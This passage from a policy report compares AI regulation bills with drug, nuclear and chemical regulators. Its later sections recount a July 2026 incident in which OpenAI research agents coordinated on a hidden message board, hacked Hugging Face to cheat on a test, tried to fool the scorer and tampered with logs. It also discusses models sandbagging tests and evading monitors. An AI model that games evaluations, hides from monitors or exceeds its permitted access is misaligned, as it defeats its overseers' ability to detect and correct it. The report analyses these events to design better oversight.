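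The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos illustrates how high the standard of proof was. The agency spent ten years preparing a rule, issued in 1989, that would have phased out nearly all products containing asbestos. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned most of the rule because the agency had not shown that a ban was the least burdensome way to deal with the risk. The court said the agency should first have weighed the costs and benefits of milder options, starting with warning labels. Because the agency lost even though scientists had better evidence of harm from asbestos than from almost any other substance, officials told GAO that they would probably not attempt another comprehensive ban.

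In 1994, GAO described ways to lower this barrier. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reported that the EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals. Congress amended the act in 2016, partly because of long-standing doubts about the EPA's authority to obtain information and restrict chemicals, according to Yen and Bowers's *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2021). The EPA published a new rule on chrysotile, the most widely used form of asbestos, in March 2024, 33 years after it lost in court.

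Toxic waste forced families out of Love Canal, in New York State, in the late 1970s, and a gas leak killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Congress responded with other laws on cleaning up waste sites and reporting chemical releases, but left this one unchanged. No single disaster prompted the 2016 reform. Chemical companies came to support it partly because states had begun to write their own rules, and a stronger federal law would override some of them.

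Expansion has not gone smoothly since. GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals and struggled to recruit staff. On 15 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the agency's 2024 rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, again partly for lack of substantial evidence. National Law Review's *Recent Federal Developments for October 2026* (2026) called this the most influential decision on the act since the asbestos case. A month earlier, more than 30 scientists, health professionals and public health advocates had urged the Senate not to weaken the act, according to SEJ's *Scientists Warn Senate TSCA Overhaul Could Put Children At Greater Risk* (2026).

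### Why two grew and one did not

| | Drugs | Nuclear inspections | Industrial chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting job | Remove adulterated and mislabelled products | Verify that states do not divert nuclear material, in practice at declared sites | Restrict chemicals that pose an unreasonable risk |
| What forced change | Elixir deaths in 1937, thalidomide in 1962 | Iraq's secret programme, found in 1991 | No single event |
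| Wait for the first major expansion | 32 years, then another 24 | 27 years | 40 years |
| Time from the event to new powers | Eight months in 1938, and a few months in 1962 | Six years | 25 years after the asbestos ruling |
| What the body already had | Field staff, laboratories and a bill before Congress | Trained inspectors, records and agreements covering all material | Broad powers on paper and little data |
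| Main obstacle | Before 1938, the government had to prove its case | States can refuse the protocol or turn inspectors away | The agency had to prove its case against each chemical |

The burden of proof explains much of the difference between drug and chemical regulation. After 1938 a company needed evidence of safety before it could sell a new drug, so each application brought the FDA data and gave its staff practice in judging it. The EPA had to find the evidence itself before it could restrict a chemical, but it lacked the data and the law made the data hard to get.

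Funding mattered less than one might expect. The EPA had about $68 million to administer the act in 1994, but nearly half went to work Congress had ordered on asbestos, lead and PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals.

The officials' ambitions also mattered. According to a Reason Foundation review, political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA documents how its officials exploited opportunities to expand their influence. EPA officials, by contrast, tended to read their own law narrowly, as a way to fill gaps in other laws. In 1985 the agency tried to hand asbestos over to the workplace safety regulator, and gave up only when Congress and environmental groups objected. The nuclear inspectors had also read their powers narrowly until Iraq embarrassed them. A broad mandate is therefore not enough if the staff interpret it narrowly.

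### Failures that people could survive

Both successful bodies grew after failures that did limited damage. The 6 missing gallons of elixir killed more than 100 people, so at the same rate the full 240 gallons would have killed more than 4,000. Inspectors prevented that because they could find the bottles and take them back. Iraq had not yet built a weapon when inspectors uncovered its programme.

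Loss of control over a very capable AI system might not allow this kind of correction. Nobody can recall a model that has copied itself to servers around the world, and if people permanently lost the ability to stop it, no legislature could learn from the mistake. Regulators could still gain broader powers in time if smaller failures came first and people noticed them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face may be one such failure, since OpenAI's agents did real damage and people stopped them. To respond as quickly as it did in 1938, Congress would have to pass a law by March 2027, but it may feel less pressure to act because the attack killed nobody, while the elixir killed children.

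Expanding a regulator's role slowly is also riskier with AI than with drugs. If training compute for leading models kept growing fivefold a year for six years, the time it took to agree the Additional Protocol, it would rise more than 15,000-fold. The trend may well slow before then, but a regulator that needs a decade to expand would probably be responding to systems nobody uses any more.

### What three cases can prove

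Three cases cannot show how often regulators grow. Even in a random sample, two successes out of three would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. These cases were not chosen at random. The FDA and the IAEA are famous partly because they grew, and less is written about agencies that stayed small or closed. Two of the three cases are also American.

It is also not certain that disasters caused the growth. Scholars of regulation often say that new laws follow crises, as Carpenter and Sin note in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), but a list of laws that followed disasters leaves out the disasters that produced no law. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap find that the 1906 act was driven partly by consumers' worries, but also by producers who wanted an advantage over their rivals and by journalists and officials who gained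 from the campaign.

The cases are more useful against absolute claims. Kelsey and thalidomide count against the claim that a regulator built for a narrow harm can never do more, and asbestos counts against the expectation that powers grow once the harm is well documented.

These cases give the least support to the strongest form of the transfer claim, because none of these bodies had to regulate something that acts on its own. The FDA went from checking labels to judging evidence, but medicines do not behave differently when someone is testing them. Iraq is the closest parallel, because its government hid its nuclear programme from inspectors. Routine inspections missed the programme for years, and it was discovered only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War.

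## Which design features let a regulator keep up with more capable systems?

The FDA could stop thalidomide because it already had the legal power to demand evidence. Legislators can similarly prepare an AI regulator for future models by deciding now what it may change, see and stop. SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the EU AI Act each have some of the necessary features. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has more of them than SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four other members of the House introduced it on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026), but Congress had not passed it by early December.

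### Changing who the law covers

Compute thresholds become outdated, so a law that contains one needs a way to revise the number. The legislature can make the changes itself or let an official make them by regulation.

The July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have let the attorney general redefine "large developer" every year from 2027, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. He would have had to consider whether companies could tell before training a model that the law would cover them, and whether outsiders could check this. He could not have added poorly funded companies or ones well behind the frontier. If he decided that such companies might cause a catastrophe, he would have had to send the Legislature a proposal instead.

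Legislators removed this power in September to satisfy opponents. Instead, according to committee staff, the state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year afterwards, whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Legislature can ignore this advice, which need not address the definition of catastrophic risk. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a US Senate bill, would similarly have the Commerce Department recommend changes to Congress every two years.

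Opponents of update powers fairly object that an unelected official could bring a company under the law without a vote, perhaps after it had spent a year planning a training run. But recommending changes to legislators is slow. If the department recommended a change in January 2027 and legislators passed it that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028. By then, at the recent rate of growth, leading models would use about five times as much training compute.

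The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend the Act's compute threshold without the legislature having to pass a new law each time. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it writes under powers the legislature has given it. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so it could stop relying on compute alone. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, can block a delegated act within three months, or six if either extends the deadline.

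The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years and could raise them but not lower them. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider gains in algorithmic efficiency, but for anyone worried about misuse, those gains are the main reason to lower the compute threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could guide an amateur through making a pathogen in 2029, the Under Secretary could say so but could not extend the law to cover the model.

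The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary more freedom over what covered developers must do. It requires rules setting minimum standards for their safety frameworks, with a review every year, whereas SB 53 lets developers write their own standards. The Act's duties could grow stricter as models improve, while more models with dangerous abilities fell below its threshold. A legislature could avoid this problem by letting the regulator raise or lower the threshold within a fixed range, such as 10^25 to 10^27.

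### Including loss of control

A regulator whose mandate covers only weapons and crime may have no authority over a model that resists correction. SB 53 and RAISE avoid part of this problem by including evasion of control among the risks they cover, but they require reports of loss of control only when someone is hurt. SB 53's July draft would also have required reports of loss of control that caused financial or property damage. Under that wording, California might have received a report of the attack on Hugging Face.

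The FRONTIER Act copies most of California's definition of catastrophic risk but adds help with making a cyber weapon to the listed routes to catastrophe. It also drops the injury condition from two kinds of incident, so a developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights. If a model copied itself to an outside server through a permission that an engineer had left open, the developer would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* similarly interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment.

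The bill could also produce too many reports because, like SB 53, it does not define loss of control. In California the injury condition screens out trivial cases, but under the FRONTIER Act a cautious lawyer might report every agent that ignored an instruction. Officials could miss an important report among thousands, so they would need to write a definition soon after the law took effect.

Some legislators define the danger by a model's abilities instead. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. The bill covers recursive self-improvement, which SB 53's definition leaves out. But developers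 already say that their models speed up their research, so a court would have to decide how much acceleration counts.

### Covering models before release

A rule that applies only when a company releases a model will miss the models it uses only internally, which may be its most capable. SB 53 covers some internal use by requiring developers to send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments. Its July draft would have required them to publish the assessments.

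The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, shows how easily legislators can leave internal models out. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system after certain incidents. It was introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others and only incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

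The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of their assessment of the risk from internal use about every three months. Outside assessors would examine internal use at the largest companies, and the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it in an emergency. EU oversight of internal use is weaker because the EU's rules mostly apply once a model reaches the market.

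Companies object that assessments of unreleased models are among their most sensitive secrets. Advocates who worry about a race have a different concern, which is that officials would learn privately from the summaries what the best unreleased models can do. The Mythos episode suggests that some of them would want to use those models. The bill limits access to people with a specific need for the information, but an intelligence agency could claim such a need.

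### Hearing about problems

Regulators need to hear about failures from companies and, when companies stay silent, from their staff. The FRONTIER Act adopts New York's 72-hour deadline for incident reports, lets the public submit reports, and requires the Commerce Department to review every report from a developer. State attorneys general could choose to receive copies.

Reports filed quickly can still be poor. A company may not know within 72 hours how an agent got out, and its lawyers will write cautiously because a false statement may carry a penalty. Developers may also look less hard for incidents if they have to report what they find. Regulators could get better reports by accepting a short notice at first and a full account later. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act let developers amend their reports.

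Whistleblower protection matters most when a company hides an incident or persuades itself that nothing reportable happened. SB 53's July draft protected contractors and suppliers as well as employees, but the signed act covers only employees who handle safety risks. Developers often hire outside firms to test their models, so the act leaves out some of the people most likely to see problems. It also may not protect an engineer who does other work and notices an agent disabling its logs.

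New York's amended act and the FRONTIER Act have no whistleblower provisions. Obernolte does not seem to oppose the idea, since he has sponsored a separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but a regulator under the FRONTIER Act alone would depend on companies and their auditors for information. The EU's general whistleblower directive covers people who report breaches of the AI Act. The usual objection to whistleblower protections is that an employee may leak trade secrets or report a colleague out of spite. Legislators can address much of this by protecting confidential reports to the regulator but not disclosures to the press.

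### Audits of the promise and audits of the result

SB 53's July draft would have required independent audits from 2030. The committee chose that date to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow, but legislators dropped the requirement in September. Illinois's frontier law, SB 315, requires audits from 2028, but the FRONTIER Act would override it, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

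California's draft audit would have checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, so a company that promised little could pass easily. The FRONTIER Act would require this kind of audit every year for developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

It also has a stricter check for very large developers, and few provisions in any frontier law or bill are so clearly designed to keep up with better models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor with a federal licence, to judge whether their framework is adequate. The IVO would report at least every six months. It would also have to tell the government within seven days if a model developed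 new abilities that undermined an earlier finding. The Under Secretary could demand extra assessments after an incident, and would have to revoke an IVO's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete.

A developer meets the IVO's standard if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is weaker than it sounds because a larger expected benefit allows a larger risk, and the most capable models will promise the largest benefits. In a hypothetical case, a model expected to bring $300 billion in benefits would pass despite a 10% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $100 billion. The bill also gives no method for valuing the permanent loss of human control, so an assessor who worried about that could fail a model that another assessor would pass.

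Critics of private auditing object that companies choose and pay their own auditors, as banks did with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The bill tells the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs remain independent of the industry. The bill also forbids payments for the annual compliance audit that depend on the result. But an IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim proved wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may attract more assessors, but it removes one reason for them to be careful. The duty to hire an IVO also begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one, so a slow or unwilling official could delay the scheme.

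Two California bills from 2025 took other approaches. SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries. The FRONTIER Act gives immunity to the assessor instead. Protecting the developer gives companies a stronger reason to take part but leaves victims with a weaker claim. AB 1405 would have addressed the quality of AI auditors through a state register and a way for people to report auditors' misconduct. It would not have decided which companies need an auditor.

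Trahan's planned rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite. She released an outline on 19 November but had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

The new audits would fill the gap that SB 53 leaves around automated research. The audit requirement will be hard to draft because every developer uses AI to write code and nobody has agreed on when that help becomes self-improvement. An auditor could check how many experiments models design and run without a person's approval, how much of the resulting code anyone reads, and whether staff could still stop the work. If a bill's only test were whether a company "engages in recursive self-improvement," each company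 could define the term to exclude itself.

### Stopping a model

The EU AI Act lets officials stop a model, but SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not. SB 53's July draft would at least have made developers disclose whether they could shut down a model in an emergency, but the September version does not require this.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process could begin with an IVO, which must refer such a risk to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait.

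A company that receives a provisional order has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after the request to decide. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, so if both sides use all their time, the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on current facts. Violations cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately breaks an order could go to prison for up to 10 years.

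Unless the Secretary says otherwise, an order also covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs, so a company could not avoid a suspension by distilling the model into a smaller one.

The power could be abused. The Commerce Secretary is a political appointee, and the bill requires the Secretary to consult the Under Secretary but not to obtain their agreement. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. An administration feuding with a developer could therefore keep the developer's new model off the market for up to 45 days while rivals released theirs.

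The bill's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk adds to this danger. It includes any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which requires only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers any model that poses such a chance today, even if the disaster is years away. That breadth would help a careful Secretary act early on signs that a model was evading control, but it would also help a vindictive one punish a company. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly.

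The bill would also limit the government, because no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under the bill. If the FRONTIER Act had been in force when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models, and officials had cited such a risk, they would have had to issue a written order with an expiry date and give the company a hearing. They could still have avoided these requirements by citing another reason, such as trade or foreign policy.

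Other proposals define the power differently. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the ability to stop their systems, without which a shutdown order could not work. It also lists milder steps, such as moving an operation to a backup or an earlier version of the system, and mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. That risk matters because a hospital or power company may depend on a model by the time officials want to switch it off. Stan (2026) reported in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* that Senate negotiators were considering requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes, and giving officials a power to block releases, which companies could challenge in court. Blocking a release would not affect a model the company was already using internally.

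### Money and staff

These powers would be of little use to an office that could not afford engineers. SB 1047 would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers, while SB 53 gave the work to existing state offices. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to write three sets of rules within 180 days, license assessors and review incident reports, among other jobs. The only money it provides is a registration fee, which covers just the cost of running the register. It also offers no special pay for technical staff. Most federal employees are on a pay scale that stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than leading developers pay experienced researchers.

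Legislators could instead charge developers, as New York does. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a federal authority modelled on bank supervision and funded by fees from the AI companies it charters, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Her proposal is a framework, not yet a bill.

Fees could easily pay for a serious technical body. The British institute's annual budget is £66 million, or about $86 million at $1.30 to the pound. Split equally among ten developers, that would be $8.6 million each. The FRONTIER Act counts a company as large only if it spends an average of at least $333 million a year on AI development, so this fee would be less than 3% of even the smallest large company's AI development spending.

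A regulator funded by ten companies may want to keep them happy, particularly if they can negotiate the fee. A legislature can reduce this risk by fixing the fee in law and forbidding companies to attach conditions to it. If the money comes from a general budget instead, a hostile administration or legislature can cut it.

### Discretion and rules

A regulator with more freedom can respond better to dangers nobody foresaw, but it can also misuse that freedom, and companies have less idea what the law requires. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Jonas Schuett and colleagues compare broad principles, such as a duty to keep AI systems safe, with specific rules, such as a duty to run a named test. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce than principles, which require officials to judge each case. But rules go out of date sooner and encourage companies to tick boxes.

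Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, supervising companies closely and building up the regulator's expertise quickly, then adding rules as people learn which precautions work. Because they assume that developers currently know best how to improve safety, their approach depends on the regulator's staff. A regulator with three engineers and only a principle to enforce would mostly have to accept what companies told it.

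American courts also make broad discretion risky. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of great economic and political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. An official who relied on a general duty to "prevent AI catastrophes" to halt a company's research would probably lose. The FRONTIER Act is safer on this point because it names development and internal use. A legislator who wants a future regulator to handle loss of control or automated research should write both into the statute, since a judge may not read a law about bioweapons as covering them.

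One possible compromise is to commit in advance to revising a rule and to gather the evidence for the revision, which Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen (2010) call "planned adaptation". They found few American examples. The best known are the national air quality standards, which the EPA must review every five years. The agency has often missed the deadline, so a schedule does not guarantee a revision, but it gives outsiders grounds to sue when none comes.

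Bommasani and colleagues advised California to provide ways to change both the numbers in an AI threshold and the measure it uses. Under SB 53, the state collects incident reports and its technology department gives yearly advice, but nobody has to act on either. Legislators could make the advice take effect automatically unless they voted against it within a few months, as the EU does. They could also require orders that use the most intrusive powers, such as halting a company's research, to expire unless an official justifies them again.

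The table compares the main features of four frontier laws and bills, with the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

| Feature | SB 53 | RAISE as amended | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can change the thresholds | The Legislature, after yearly advice | The Legislature | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The Under Secretary, but only upwards |
| Loss of control | A route to catastrophe, but reportable mainly if someone is hurt | As in SB 53 | One of four named risks in the Code of Practice | A route to catastrophe, and reportable even if nobody is hurt |
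| Internal use | Confidential summaries to the state | As in SB 53 | Limited before a model reaches the market | Summaries, outside assessment and emergency orders |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees who handle safety risks | None in the act | Through a general EU directive | None |
| Independent audits | Dropped from the bill (Illinois's SB 315 requires them from 2028) | None | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions | Yearly, plus assessments at least every six months for the largest companies |
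| Power to stop a model | None | None | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Orders of up to 45 days, then renewable 90-day orders |
| Funding | State budget | Charges on large developers | Commission budget | Fees that cover registration only |

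## Could harm-based institutions handle systems more capable than people?

No regulator has had to deal with a system more capable than people. The closest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out. According to published accounts, companies discovered, stopped and explained the attack without help from a regulator.

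### The attack and who noticed it

In May and June OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training tasks, OpenAI gave each agent its own problem, with no internet access or way to contact the others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message between agents to 12 May and their first unauthorised use of the internet to 26 May. An internal team noticed both behaviours late that month. But the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the agents' message board, and testing resumed after some repairs.

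OpenAI's agents had rebuilt the message board by 8 July. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI had set them. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion. On 19 July, an alert at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced the attack to their own agents on 20 July, and the company said so publicly the next day. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

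The agents were trying to raise their scores. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many agents had already found the right answers by cheating but expected the scorer to check their methods too. It did not, so their attack on another company gained them nothing.

OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three people worked at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July, so they did not cover the two months in which the behaviour developed. The investigators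 found that about 1,200 agents used the message board. Within four hours the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

### What the law required at each point

| Date in 2026 | What happened | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet | Probably no report due, because nobody was hurt | The AI Office cannot yet enforce the rules, and the act exempts testing before release |
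| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | A report due only if the agents used deception that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk | As in May |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | No duty on Hugging Face, because the law binds frontier developers and not their victims | As in May |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents | If a report is due, OpenAI has until 4 August | As in May |
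| 2 August | The AI Office gains its enforcement powers | No change | The AI Office can demand documents, though the exemption for testing may still protect OpenAI |

The attempts to trick the scorer and tamper with logs are a stronger reason to report the incident to California than the break-in. SB 53 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. This test was designed to provoke hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that a scorer is neither a control nor a monitoring system, or that cheating on a test does not increase the risk of a disaster with more than 50 casualties. The public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law keeps these reports confidential.

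A report would have been most useful in early June, a month before the attack. If the law had covered the behaviour that the internal team saw in late May, the 15-day deadline would have fallen by about mid-June. An employee on that team might also have had a protected right to warn the state, but only if their job involved assessing safety risks and the danger seemed serious enough. The second condition would have been hard to meet, because a few agents leaving notes on a software server would hardly have looked like a catastrophe.

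The EU may have clearer authority over part of the attack. The unreleased model did most of the damage, but agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated one of the break-in methods and copied some private data into a public dataset. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, the Commission would not have to argue that its powers extend to a model still in testing.

The British and American institutes could have helped only if OpenAI had invited them, since neither can demand a company's records. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the terms OpenAI set for METR and Redwood, and wanted the law to require the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American air crash. METR has also called for companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst,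 according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

No official in California could have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. The Commerce Department had used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, but these restrict who may use a model and might not have ended an automated test. OpenAI began stopping the tests itself on 19 July, the day its agents gained administrator access to one of its computing clusters. It later quarantined the main model's weights and delayed its frontier training runs.

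The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but they would not have prevented the break-in either, because OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until six days after it ended. Such an order could have determined when training resumed, which OpenAI decided alone.

### What more capable systems would change

The July agents were fairly easy to catch. They crashed a server, got in one another's way and wrote down their reasoning where investigators could read it. A system more capable than people might do none of this, so a tool that failed in July would probably fail against it too. Some tools would still be useful, but for narrower purposes than their designers intended.

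A power to block releases cannot prevent harm that happens before release, as it did in July, but monitoring inside the company can help. In a section heading of its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its public products "would have detected" the incident as unsafe. OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the tests to learn what the models could do, but a developer can let a model attempt an attack and still monitor it. SB 53 already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so if a developer promised in its framework to monitor internal agents as closely as its public products, California could enforce that. However, OpenAI made its claim with hindsight, and a system that understood the monitor might avoid triggering it.

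Models that recognise tests weaken the evidence that regulators rely on most. Some of the July agents read the published paper and code behind their test and shaped their work to suit the scorer they imagined. A more capable model could use the same insight to do badly on purpose. Because a model can hide an ability more easily than it can fake one, a result that shows dangerous ability would still justify safeguards, but a clean result would be little evidence that the ability is absent. The July agents did fake their answers, but they broke into another company to cheat at a hacking test, which demonstrated the ability that the test was meant to measure.

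A regulator would need evidence from ordinary use, such as incident logs and staff reports, to check a clean result. OpenAI found the early signs of cheating by having AI monitors read the agents' written reasoning from training. It had tuned those monitors after the attack to look for this behaviour, so their success does not show they would have caught it beforehand. They would also fail if models stopped reasoning in words people can follow.

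If AI systems did most of a company's research and made it four times as fast, each of SB 53's quarterly summaries of risk from internal use would cover what used to be a year of progress. A legislature could instead require a new summary whenever a model's test scores or training compute rose by a set amount. Compute thresholds would still identify the companies to watch, since automated researchers need chips for their experiments. Whistleblower protection would be less useful because fewer employees would see the work.

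Reporting deadlines are already slower than the agents. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, and another posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The attack lasted about three days, so even a report due 72 hours after the first break-in would have arrived as the attack ended. Reports can still warn other companies and show legislators what went wrong. Hugging Face's disclosure probably also helped OpenAI connect its own alert to the attack within a day.

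For events this fast, the only useful response is one the company has prepared in advance, such as monitoring that automatically halts a run. A regulator can inspect that system beforehand, just as a fire inspector checks sprinklers because the fire brigade cannot arrive in the first minute. SB 53 does not require companies to have such a system.

All of these tools depend on people being able to read the logs and switch the system off. If a system could hide what it was doing from its overseers and had copied itself elsewhere, the company could not carry out a regulator's orders, even if the regulator had every power in the FRONTIER Act. This is the strongest argument for forbidding such systems instead of supervising them.

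### A bill that would ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies heavily on the attack on Hugging Face and quotes the agents' messages. It also warns that AI could help make biological weapons, so the sponsors made the harm-based case and the AGI-stakes case together.

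The bill would ban developing or deploying superintelligence, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It defines superintelligence as any system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or strip it of power. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also included systems that match people across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so, which would have banned AGI too.

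The definition is hard to apply before training because a developer cannot be sure whether a model will outperform people in most domains, and there is no agreed way to count domains. The bill would therefore restrict development mainly through its other provisions. It would immediately pause development of systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. By Epoch AI's estimate, that would stop even new models trained with only as much computation as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

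The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The bill's summary, as Stan describes it, gives no date, so a president who wanted a longer pause could leave posts empty. After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.

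Roll Call also describes a ban on systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Stan calls self-modification a warning sign for the department to watch for, which is much milder than a ban. The abilities Crowell & Moring listed in the definition of superintelligence, such as continuing to run when a person tries to switch the system off, seem to belong among these precursors. If the bill bans the precursors outright, it might cover models already on sale, since several developers have been unable to rule out that their models could help a novice make a biological weapon. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

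Under Sen. Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI, a person who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. A company could be forced to dissolve, a penalty the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty" (MeriTalk, *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*). By contrast, SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

Some employees of the leading developers endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The main objection, which Casar acknowledged, is that an American pause without an international agreement would let other countries catch up. The bill would impose the pause at once and direct the government to seek such an agreement, using export controls in the meantime, but the agreement might never come.

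### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

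The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean any AI, so the Accord names superintelligence only in its title. A week earlier, Trump had told the United Nations, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. An outside auditor with access to OpenAI's records might have found the message board in June. But OpenAI could have chosen how much the auditor saw, as it could when it invited METR.

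### Did naming the stakes produce stronger powers?

| Measure | How it describes the danger | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Weapons, autonomous crime and evading control | None | In force |
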